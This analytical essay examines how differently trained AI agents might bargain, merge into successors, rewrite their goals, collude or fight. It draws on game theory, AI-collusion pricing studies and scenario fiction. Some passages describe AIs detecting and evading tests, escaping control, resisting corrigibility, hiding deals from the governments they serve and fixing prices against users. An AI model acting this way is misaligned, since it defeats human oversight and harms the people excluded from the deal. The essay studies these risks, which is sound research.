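In all these experiments the researchers wrote or chose the rewards and set w themselves, so the blends are like the designed compromise in model C from the first section. The experiments show that researchers can mix trained tendencies in chosen proportions, but not that the resulting model has a stable goal it would pursue in unfamiliar situations, which the parties to a merger would need.

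### Giving the successor its goal and checking it

A merged successor must have the goal the agents agreed on, and each agent must be able to confirm that it does. There is no known way to ensure either for capable neural networks.

AI 2027 describes giving a superintelligence an agreed goal as impossible today, but predicts it will be easy once someone can reliably align a superintelligence with a written specification, because that specification could be a treaty. As a modest precedent, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. But those scenarios again involved choices between described outcomes, which is a much easier test than years of independent action.

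Much of the plot of AI 2027 depends on this step. The American company, OpenBrain, fails to give Agent-4 the goals it intended. Its tests don't show conclusively whether Agent-4 has those goals, partly because they are shorter and simpler than real work and Agent-4 can recognise them. Agent-4 then gives Agent-5 the goal it wants within about a month. Gatlen puts the chance of that at 7.4% and expects Agent-4 would delay building its replacement. If AIs find it as hard as people do to control what their successors want, they have good reason to be wary of mergers.

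A treaty is also harder to check than a specification. A developer that writes its own specification wants to find any fault in the resulting model, whereas each party to a merger wants to find faults that favour the other side and may want to hide those that favour itself.

Both sides can easily check that the successor is the model they built together. They can keep copies of its parameters and compare them digit by digit, so neither can swap in a different model unnoticed. They can also agree on the training data and code and each repeat the training. But these checks don't reveal the successor's goals, and an expert saboteur could choose training data that looks harmless to a less capable partner. Testing the successor's behaviour has the same weakness as OpenBrain's tests, since a model that can detect when it's being tested may behave differently afterwards.

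The agents could reduce the stronger agent's advantage by having the weaker agent design the successor and the stronger agent inspect it, since the stronger agent would be more likely to spot a trick. But the successor might then be less capable than the stronger agent. In that case, the stronger agent would have to give up some of its power or trust the successor to improve itself without changing its goal.

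Human negotiators in the other ending of AI 2027 face a similar difficulty. The United States and China consider several deals to slow AI development. Neither government is convinced, despite its engineers' estimates, that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to be seen giving in, so at first they do nothing.

Developers' control over their models could also rule out a merger. Many safety proposals aim to make AI systems corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. According to *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to people in a different way. If the developers of A and B can each shut down their own model, the successor would need a rule for cases where only one developer wants to stop it. The post describes this difficulty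 in merging as a competitive disadvantage for corrigible AIs. A developer might also see it as a safeguard, since its model couldn't merge without giving up a property that the developer can test for.

### Agents that change their own goals

Agents could also reach a common goal by rewriting themselves instead of building a successor. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do most of what people can) might have good reason to do this. An agent normally protects its goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, will usually not switch to maximising thumbtacks, because switching would lead to fewer paperclips. But other agents may treat it better if it changes its goal. Suppose it promises to help a partner in return for a favour, and the partner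 expects it to break the promise once it has the favour. If the agent changes its goal so that it wants to keep the promise, the partner can believe it.

In most cases where an agent has reason to change its goal, it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal.

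In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its utility function to give equal weight to both products. Both expect this to produce more paperclips and more thumbtacks than they would get otherwise. But if every resource suits both products equally well, the new function gives the same score to every mix of the two, including all thumbtacks. The paperclip maximiser would have given up its goal without any guarantee of a single paperclip, so the agents would also need to agree on a ratio.

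Changing goals in stages can lead an agent to an outcome it would have rejected at the start. In the paper's example, the two allies meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, and giving in would produce 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The allies' half-and-half function scores war at 40 and giving in at 50, so they give in. The former paperclip maximiser agreed to both changes, but it now wants to get rid of paperclips, and the outcome is the worst possible by its original goal.

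In this way, bargaining can produce a goal that an agent would have rejected at the start. A veto doesn't prevent this, because by the second bargain the agent is using its veto to protect a different goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent could protect itself by agreeing to the first change only on the condition that any later changes also be improvements by its original goal. But an ally may trust the agent less if earlier goals still influence what it does.

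Checking is harder here than in a merger. An agent gains most if others believe it has changed when it hasn't. It could also change sincerely but hide a program that later restores its old goal, though after the change the agent would want to find and remove that program. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Dai proposed a trusted third party for the same purpose, but pointed out that if groups of AIs keep combining, the last two groups will have no third party left to ask.

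Miller and colleagues expect the most extreme result when many AIs compete for barely enough resources to survive. Suppose each agent devotes a fraction p of its utility function to being a good ally and a dangerous enemy, and agents with a higher p get more resources. If they all have the same technology and even a slight disadvantage is fatal, each has to raise p a little above its neighbours', and p approaches 1. The survivors end up with nearly the same goal, whatever their developers trained them to want, and keep almost nothing of the goals they were trying to protect.

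They could avoid this by agreeing on a maximum for p, such as one half. Each agent would then have to worry that others were secretly exceeding the limit, for instance by showing a higher p only to a neighbour whose help they wanted. The argument is also purely theoretical, and it assumes that agents can rewrite their goals precisely and show others that they have done so, neither of which current neural networks can do.

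## Would a compromise last or keep being renegotiated?

Any compromise, including an agreement to limit how far agents rewrite themselves, would last only while each agent gained more from keeping it than from breaking it. In bargaining theory, the terms depend on what each agent could get alone, which can change soon after they agree.

Suppose A and B have been making staged releases, worth 7 to each. A's developer then offers it another project, which would require abandoning this one. If the other project is worth 5 to A, A still prefers the deal with B. If it is worth 8, A would rather leave, and B has to offer A more or end up with nothing.

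### Bargaining afresh or changing as little as possible

A and B could bargain again as if they had never had a deal, or they could change the old deal just enough to keep A in it. Either way, they end up with a mix of staged and fast releases, and any such mix gives B 7/3 × (10 − U_A).

1. In a fresh bargain, the Nash solution maximises (U_A − 8) × 7/3 × (10 − U_A). This is highest halfway between 8 and 10, so A gets 9 and B gets 7/3 × 1 ≈ 2.33. The agents choose the fast release two-thirds of the time.
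2. With the smallest change, A gets 8 (strictly, a shade more) and B gets 7/3 × 2 ≈ 4.67. The agents choose the fast release one-third of the time.

| A's outside option | Fresh Nash bargain (A, B) | Smallest change (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| 5 | 7.5, 5.83 | 7, 7 |
| 8 | 9, 2.33 | 8, 4.67 |

When the outside option is 5, bargaining again from scratch changes the terms even though A did not intend to leave, while the smallest-change rule keeps them the same.

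Before knowing whose position would improve, both agents would prefer the second rule. If each was equally likely to be offered an outside project worth 8, each would expect (9 + 2.33)/2 ≈ 5.67 under fresh bargaining and (8 + 4.67)/2 ≈ 6.33 under the smallest change. Once A has the offer, it may object that the second rule gives it nothing beyond what it could get by walking out. But the rule also gives both agents less reason to work on outside options they don't intend to use. Under fresh bargaining, raising its option from 0 to 5 gains A half a point, so A would give up as much as half a point to do it.

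Once A actually has the better option, though, it would like to forget the rule and demand 9. It needs some reason not to.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Economists first worked out the smallest-change rule for wages. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) studied a firm and a worker who can each leave without penalty and trade at a market wage that moves randomly. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so both gain from a steady wage. A contract is self-enforcing if neither ever has an incentive to break it. In the best such contract, each market wage has a range around it, and the contract wage moves only as far as it must to get into the current range. If the contract wage is $20 and the range is $18 to $24, it stays at $20. If the market rises and the range becomes $22 to $28, the contract wage rises only to $22.

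*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) extended this to two households that share their incomes and may both dislike risk. Their version of the rule amounts to adjusting the weights in a joint goal. Each situation has a range of weights at which both households would stay. Last period's weights carry over if they are in the current range, and otherwise move to the nearest end of it. For A and B, equal weights are still in range when A's outside option is 5. When it is 8, A's weight has to rise to 0.7, where the staged and fast releases tie, and the agents then choose the mix that gives A just enough to stay.

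The weights in a joint goal can stay fixed while each agent's payoff rises and falls. For example, equal weights would move A and B to the overnight release described earlier, which is worse for B, without anyone reopening the deal. Weights can also change without renegotiation if they follow a rule set in advance, as when Alice and Bob settle Critch and Russell's bet or an impatient agent's share shrinks over time.

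Under the best contract, the weights also depend on past events. If A's outside option later falls back to 0, A keeps its higher weight until B would rather leave. Ligon and colleagues compare this contract with a simpler rule that returns to the original weights whenever possible. Under the best contract, a transfer is partly a gift and partly a loan, so a household can be repaid later for what it gives up today. The simpler rule does worse because it doesn't allow this repayment.

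The reason A might not demand 9 is that it expects to need B's restraint in future. Here is a version with easy arithmetic. Each month a coin toss decides whether A or B controls the release. Whoever has control could pick its own favourite, worth 10 to it and nothing to the other, or pick the staged release. If they never compromise, each averages 5 a month. If they always do, each gets 7. Compromising costs the agent in control 3 points now and gains it 2 points in every later month. If δ is what a point next month is worth today, it will compromise as long as

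2 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

which requires δ to be at least 0.6. At 0.5, the future gain is worth only 2 points and the agent takes its favourite. A penalty of 1 point for breaking the deal would close the gap.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, found a similar threshold in a general model. People who are patient enough share their risks fully in the long run, but the best deal less patient people can sustain always leaves some risk unshared. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The dynamics of political compromise*, studied two parties whose strength changes over time, with the party in power deciding the allocation. That party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been even stronger since it last took power. They also found that requiring a supermajority can produce less compromise, plausibly because protecting the losing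 side makes it less harmful for a party to break a deal and later lose power.

These models have had some success predicting how people behave. Ligon and colleagues tested theirs on household records from three Indian villages. It predicted consumption better than a model in which villagers pool all their risks, and better than the version without memory. It explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income, but overestimated how much wealthier households consumed. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on AI agents.

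### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

A self-enforcing deal depends on what happens after someone breaks it. If A takes the fast release after promising a staged one, B could refuse to cooperate ever again. But that would hurt B too, and A could suggest that they forget the breach and go back to getting 7 each. If A expects B to agree, the threat of losing B's cooperation won't deter A from breaking the deal.

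Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a future that both players like less than another future it provides for. An agreement that threatens permanent mutual punishment fails this test, because both players would rather return to the cooperation it also provides for.

The remedy is to punish the cheater in a way that rewards the victim. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets nothing. After one player cheats, it has to cooperate for a round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. The victim gets 5 points in the punishment round, so it has no reason to cancel it. The cheater gains 2 points by cheating and loses 3 in the next round, so cheating brings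 no net gain if δ is at least 2/3. The cheater also accepts the punishment, since refusing would earn it 1 point immediately but lead to another round at 0 instead of 3.

Farrell and Maskin's general condition has the same two parts. For each player, there must be a way to hold it below its normal payoff, even when it responds as well as it can, while the other player gets at least its own normal payoff. Thirty years later, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that nearly all two-player games have an agreement that is both Pareto-optimal and weakly renegotiation-proof, provided the players are patient enough.

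Two patient agents can usually write a deal that they won't both want to abandon after a breach. But the test for a "weakly renegotiation-proof" deal compares only the possible futures within that deal, so the agents might still find a different deal that they both prefer. Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger test that rules this out, but some games have no deal that passes it. Even under a deal that passes both tests, an agent that has become stronger can still demand better terms.

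### When an expected shift prevents the deal

If the agents can see a change in power coming, they may never reach a deal. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to war. Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to reach one, and one of his answers is that a state may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its future strength.

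Suppose that controlling a disputed territory is worth 10 points a year and each year's points count 90% as much as the previous year's, so permanent control is worth 100 points. War takes 10 points from each side. The declining side has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance from next year on.

- If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.
- If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole territory, worth 10. From next year it will have to accept whatever makes it just willing not to fight, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, or 9 in today's terms. The total is 19.

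It fights, although dividing the benefits 70 to 30 for ever would be worth 70 to it and 30 to the rising side, against 60 and 20 from war. Both want that deal. But next year the rising side could insist on 90% and the declining side would give in, so the promise is worthless. In Fearon's notation, if p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war as a fraction of one year's full control, then war follows when

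δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01. Neither party has misjudged the other or hidden anything. The declining party fears the peace it would have to accept, rather than a later attack.

Deciding the outcome by lottery doesn't prevent renegotiation. If one side has a 90% chance of winning a war, the two sides could avoid the losses of fighting by rolling a ten-sided die, with the stronger side winning on nine of the ten numbers. But if the stronger side loses the roll, it can go to war anyway, which raises its overall chance of taking everything to 99%.

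Repeated dealings don't always help either. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, and the victim couldn't retaliate in the next round. An AI agent that could revoke another's access to their shared systems would be in a similar position. More generally, the advantage of striking first can be so large that no peaceful split holds. If one side has a 70% chance of winning when it attacks first and 40% when it waits to be attacked, a peaceful split can hold only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting are at least 30% of what is at stake.

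The rising side can sometimes preserve the deal by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets compensation, the old European practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example. But concessions can make things worse if the thing conceded is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Small, gradual concessions are safer. In Fearon's model, war over a source of power happens only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in one side's military prospects.

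The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states racing to build advanced AI. The argument seems to fit AI agents too, with a scheduled upgrade in place of the growing army. If B knows that A's developer will replace A with a much stronger version next month, a fair division of the next year's work has to survive the upgrade. *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* models a milder case, in which parties can always compromise when the next election is far away but may stall when it is close, even though immediate agreement is always efficient. B might likewise do less harm by stalling than by fighting, and stalling is the more realistic danger for most agents today.

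### What a third agent changes

When three agents compromise, any two may be able to leave the third together, whereas an agent in a two-way compromise can only leave alone. Suppose A, B and C share 100 units of computing time, and any two of them can decide how to divide it.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 | A and C |
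| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | B and C |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | A (B is indifferent) |

B would support the last proposal too if A offered it 51. Every possible division has the same problem. A split is safe only if each pair already has at least 100 units between them, because otherwise that pair could take all 100 and both do better. The three pairs' totals would then have to add up to at least 300. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so the totals count the 100 units twice and add up to exactly 200. In game theory terms, the core (the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on for itself) is empty.

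Under a unanimity rule, by contrast, all three agents have to approve any new division, so every division that uses all 100 units is stable, because any change would leave someone with less. That includes unfair divisions, which makes the first agreement very important. If only A has a veto, so that every deal must include it, A can play B and C against each other until it gets everything, and the only stable split gives A all 100 units.

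Losses from reopening a deal have a more gradual effect. If a pair that breaks away loses k units, it has 100 − k left to share, so it gains only if the third agent had more than k. A division is therefore stable exactly when no agent has more than k units. An equal split becomes stable once k reaches 33.3. At k = 50, a split of 50, 50 and 0 is also stable, because the agent with nothing can't offer either of the others a better deal.

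Irreversible transfers also help, but only with resources the agents have already used. Once they have used half the computing time as agreed, they can't renegotiate that half, but their agreement on the remaining 50 units is as unstable as it was on the original 100. Fearon's problem also returns if an irreversible transfer makes its recipient stronger.

Bold points out in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that much of the theory of self-enforcing contracts lets the whole group coordinate on a deal but assumes that a breakaway subgroup can't. When she allows subgroups to make their own deals, an agent on the verge of leaving gets an amount that depends on past events combined with the current income of the others who might leave with it. For AI agents, the smallest-change rule is therefore much better supported for a pair than for a larger group.

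### Could AI agents bind themselves?

People use courts to hold each other to contracts. AI agents may have another method, because their code can be read. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma above, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits something else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this arrangement a program equilibrium in 2004. It allows cooperation in a single round, without reputation or a court.

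Requiring an exact copy is impractical, since two companies' programs would differ in some trivial way and then defect. Later designs base the choice on what the other program does. In one, by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and all the others copy it. Against this design, a program that always defects gets 5 with 5% probability and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2.

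These results are theorems, but their assumptions are demanding:

- Each agent sees the code that will really make the decision.
- Nobody can change the code after the inspection.
- Reading or simulating the code reveals what it will do.

Current language models fall short on all three. Developers usually keep the parameters of their most capable models secret, so a partner company's agent couldn't read them. An operator can change an agent's prompt, tools or underlying model at any time. And even with all the parameters, no one can reliably predict what a model will do in a new situation. Simulation looks more promising than reading the parameters, since running a copy of a model is easy, but the copy would need exactly the same inputs as the original and might behave differently if it detected the simulation. Some forum writers add that breaking a deal and escaping the consequences may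 be easier for software than for people, because software can copy itself and hide.

Program equilibrium also doesn't say which deal the agents will make. Programs can enforce 7 each, or 9 for A and 2.33 for B, or the reverse. An agent that can bind itself then has a reason to bind itself to its preferred deal before the other does. Suppose each can commit in advance to accept nothing below 9:

| Worth to A, B | B stays flexible | B commits |
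|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 7, 7 | 2.33, 9 |
| A commits | 9, 2.33 | 0, 0 |

If A has visibly committed, B's best reply is to accept 2.33. If neither can see what the other has done, there is a balanced outcome in which each commits with probability 6/13, or about 46%. Both then commit, and get nothing, in about one negotiation in five. Each gets 4.85 on average, less than the 5 they would average by tossing a coin between the fast and slow releases.

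In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote AI 2027, named this dynamic "commitment races". The agent that commits first wins, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. Learning can even hurt an agent, because if it finds out that its rival has committed, it will see that it should give in. A rival that expects this has more reason to commit. Yudkowsky's suggestion of sometimes refusing unfair offers would help. If B accepted a demand for 9 with a probability just below 7/9, A would get slightly less than 7 on average, so it would gain nothing by committing. But this works only if the agents roughly agree that 7 each is fair.

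Inspectable code would therefore make deals easier to keep, though possibly harder to reach. It would also do much to solve Fearon's problem, because an agent that was gaining power could prove that it would honour the old terms once it became stronger. But the proof would have to cover the stronger version of the agent, which may not exist yet.

### Does a merged successor end the bargaining?

If A and B build a successor and shut down, neither remains to demand better terms. The fact that A could have got 8 elsewhere gives the successor no reason to renegotiate, and like most agents it has reason to protect its goal. This is the strongest argument that a merger would last. Until the handover is complete, however, one side can still gain strength and pull out, which staged replacement is meant to deter.

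A mistake in the successor's goal would be just as permanent. If A and B agreed on equal weights but the successor actually gives A's goal a weight of 0.75, it will choose the fast release every time. If A and B were still separate agents, B would notice it was getting nothing and reopen the deal. After a merger, nobody would both want to do that and be able to.

The goal could also drift. The argument that an agent protects its goal assumes that the agent knows its goal and can control its own training. A successor built from a neural network might be able to do neither, and each further round of training could change its weights slightly. A large successor might also run as thousands of copies that learn from different work. If the copies' goals drifted apart, they would be differently trained agents with something to bargain about again.

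Newcomers are a problem even for a perfectly built successor. Suppose the successor gives equal weight to both goals and makes staged releases, which score 7 by both A's and B's standards. A new agent, D, offers it computing power in return for changes to the software. The result would score 14 by A's standards and 1 by B's, an average of 7.5, so the successor accepts. B would have vetoed the offer, but it gave up its veto when it merged with A. B's goal still counts for half of every decision, as agreed, but the outcome is much worse for B than before. Two agents that expected newcomers could write a minimum payoff for each side into the successor's goal. The successor would then turn down offers like D's, including some that would have benefited both sides in the long run.

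Merging ends bargaining between the original parties, but not with anyone else. It also removes the agents that would have noticed if the merger went wrong.

### Models that get replaced

Agents working together today don't merge, and the most likely reason for reopening a deal between them is that a developer retrains or replaces one of them. Suppose a new version of A cares more about speed and scores the staged release at 4 instead of 7, while both agents' outside options stay the same. A new Nash bargain maximises U_A × 7/6 × (10 − U_A), which gives the fast release a one-sixth chance and the new A a score of 5. B's score falls by more than a point, to about 5.83, because another company changed A's training.

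The smallest-change rule would keep the staged release, since 4 is still better than nothing. But the new version never agreed to that rule and may have no record of the deal. How much of the deal carries over depends on what someone wrote down, whether the new model reads it, and whether its training or instructions lead it to honour what its predecessor promised. Such a deal would make more sense as a commitment by the company that runs the agent, because the company outlasts any one model and has a reputation to lose.

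The prospect of replacement can also weaken a deal in advance. When A and B took turns at random to control the release, the deal held only if each valued next month's points at 0.6 or more. An agent that expects a 50% chance of replacement before next month, and cares only about what happens while it is in use, values them at 0.5 at most, so it would take its favourite release now. An agent that cares about the software itself would still count later releases, but it would have to guess how its replacement and its partner would treat each other.

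It is hard to measure how often relative strength changes. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the lead in AI capability between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. If each change led to new bargaining, the leading models would renegotiate any compromise soon after reaching it.

Epoch's count is only a rough sign of bargaining power. The top model's lead in general capability can be very small, and that model may not be assigned to the task. More importantly, an agent's outside option depends on its permissions, its budget and whether its operator has another supplier, and a capability score measures none of these. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, general capability didn't fully explain which model got the larger share. Even a real change in outside options often makes no difference to the agreement. In the running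 example, A's option can rise from 0 to 4 without changing the Nash agreement, and from 0 to 7 without changing anything under the smallest-change rule. A deal may be more likely to reopen when a company switches its agent to a new supplier's model than when the top-ranked model changes, and Epoch's count doesn't measure how often companies switch.

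## Would a mix of differently trained agents protect people or bargain around them?

Whether a compromise lasts matters most to the agents that made it. Everyone else has to live with its terms. Suppose A and B find that they can improve a staged release by secretly recording what users type, which uncovers bugs sooner:

| Option | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | 7 | 7 | 5 |
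| Staged release with recording | 8 | 8 | −20 |

Both agents prefer to record, so they agree to, and the result is Pareto-optimal for the two of them. The users are not a party to the deal, so they cannot veto it. They are safe only if one of the agents cares about them or someone else can block the deal.

Agents with different aims might protect people in two ways. They might fail to agree on anything harmful, or one of them might bargain on people's behalf.

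### Could differences prevent a deal?

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that AI systems find it harder to collude when they differ. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, was answering a common view that highly capable systems assigned to check one another would inevitably join forces against their supervisors. He lists six conditions that affect how easily they could do so:

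| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one system defects | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared |

Suppose one system writes a misleading safety report and five others review it, each with an independent 40% chance of exposing the problem. The chance that none of them exposes it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the reviewers are copies of one model and all react the same way, that chance is 60%.

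Different training helps with only one of the six conditions. A and B have different aims, but there are only two of them, they talk freely and they decide on releases month after month. Drexler claims that designers can arrange systems so that they don't collude, which is weaker than claiming that any mix is safe. His later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, describes one arrangement in which competing systems propose and criticise plans, people choose a plan, specialised agents carry it out, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people.

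Critics on AI forums reply that if twenty systems far more capable than people could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do so that their designers hadn't foreseen. Copies of one model might cooperate without communicating, since each could expect the others to reason as it does. One commentator accepts that Drexler's argument holds for large, carefully designed groups but expects two systems in a simple contest to collude as they become more capable.

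King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a related proposal, in which agents partly aligned with different human values restrain one another's extremes. The researchers prompted some AI systems to prioritise human welfare, some to prioritise the environment and some to have no particular priority, then tried to push them towards extreme positions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude resisted, but this rigidity also made them harder to correct. The differences came from prompts, so this is weak evidence about agents whose training differs.

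### What happened to buyers in mixed markets

Price-fixing is a bargain at other people's expense. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing different AI sellers prevents it, using repeated pricing games between sellers based on the DeepSeek-R1 model. Two patient sellers settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. That figure fell to 10% when one seller cared only about the short run, and to 7% when one had less data about past prices. It was also lower with more sellers, at only 3% for five patient ones. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one still gave 21%, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

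Patience and access to data are settings a firm can choose, so these results bear only indirectly on training. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested models from four developers. Four sellers set prices 200 times without communicating. In this market, moving from the competitive price to the cartel price earns the sellers a combined 0.48 more per round and costs buyers 0.66.

The sellers' score below is 0 if they earn competitive profits and 1 if they earn cartel profits. The buyers' score is 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the cartel price.

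| Sellers | Sellers' score | Buyers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The market with one of each model was nearly competitive, but sellers earned more when Gemini was mixed with Claude than when either model was in a market of its own. Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the cartel price of 2.05, then lowered its price for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped changing it. Markets that included Gemini therefore tended to settle at a higher price. The sellers' score averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance.

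The individual rows are tentative because none of the two-model effects stayed statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing several mixes, and the fully mixed market's effect stayed significant on only one of two tests. Lee also used each developer's cheapest models with their reasoning turned down or off. Still, the results count against the simple idea that buying from different suppliers keeps a market competitive.

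Unlike Lee's sellers, the agents in a simulation by Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, could negotiate. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one deal. The drinks cost the sellers $1.50 each. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed.

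Models from three developers, acting as sellers, easily agreed on a deal that would hurt their customers but had trouble keeping it. The first breach saved customers one cent. Better enforcement, such as a merger or inspectable code, would have helped the sellers and harmed the customers.

### A representative at the table

If AI systems are going to make deals anyway, people could gain if one of those systems is faithful to them. It would agree to a value handshake only if it considered the terms better than fighting. What it could secure for people would depend on its alternatives to a deal and its attitude to risk.

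The AI Futures Project's fictional 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* follows such a deal. By December 2027 in the story, an American system called Elara-3 is faithful to the people it serves. Agent-4, from another American company, has escaped and is running in more than a dozen countries. Deep-2 has great influence over the Chinese government. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have their own goals and have secretly gained control of weapons, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world.

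Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a settlement. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth, Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. The three then design a successor to enforce the deal, much like the one in AI 2027.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 therefore get three quarters of space, even though they would probably lose a war. In the scenario, Elara-3 agrees to this because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything. The other two are more willing to gamble, partly because they expect the United States to overtake them if they wait.

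The scenario doesn't derive the split, but a Nash bargain can show how much these assumptions matter. Treat Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one party that values space in proportion to its share and has a 10% chance of winning all of it in a war. Elara-3 has the other 90% chance. Let its utility be the square root of its share, so that all of space is worth 1, and subtract C for the harm a war would do. If x is Elara-3's share, the solution maximises

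(0.9 − x) × (√x − 0.9 + C)

| Harm of war to Elara-3 (C) | Elara-3's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 27% |

If Elara-3 were indifferent to both risk and the harm of war, it would get 90%. Its caution alone therefore lowers people's share by only about five percentage points. Elara-3's share falls to the story's 25% only if C is about 1.05, which means that Elara-3 considers the harm of a war slightly greater than the benefit of winning all of space.

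Elara-3 may still have bargained well. If people feel the same way about war, they should prefer peace and a quarter of space to a war that gives them a 90% chance of getting all of it. But the reluctance to cause harm that makes a system faithful also makes threats against it more effective.

The share also depends on whether any system is faithful. The scenario's author notes that with more developers, at least one is more likely to succeed, and is more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. More developers also make at least one failure more likely. If each of three developers independently has a 30% chance of building a faithful system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%, and the chance that at least one fails is 97%.

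The outcome also depends on what the systems want. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little for Earth, so they lose almost nothing by giving it up. If they had wanted its land and energy, Elara-3 would have had to bargain for those too. Their own two-to-one split reflects Deep-2's greater computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership.

Even a successful deal covers only those whom one of the negotiating parties represents. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about a public arms-control treaty. China's leaders rely on Deep-2, but it secures half of space for itself and nothing for them, and the leaders later lose power.

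The author thought the deal could plausibly collapse, and chose the version where it holds largely because that version was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything.

### Would AI systems still need human law?

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people don't need AI systems to share their values if everyone lives under the same law. He compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. If the machines apply the same law to people that they use to keep the peace among themselves, he expects people to live comfortably on their savings.

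Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that systems able to merge would not need laws among themselves. Once merged, they would have no disputes for a court to settle. Working to preserve today's legal institutions would then do little to protect people, because the machines wouldn't depend on them.

Dai also worried that a system people can shut down may be unable to merge with others, putting it at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a group of merged systems and a controllable system start at the same size, but the merged group grows by 10% a year and the controllable system by 5%. After 20 years, the controllable system would make up only 28% of their combined size. People could still correct the system representing them, but it would have much less to bargain with.

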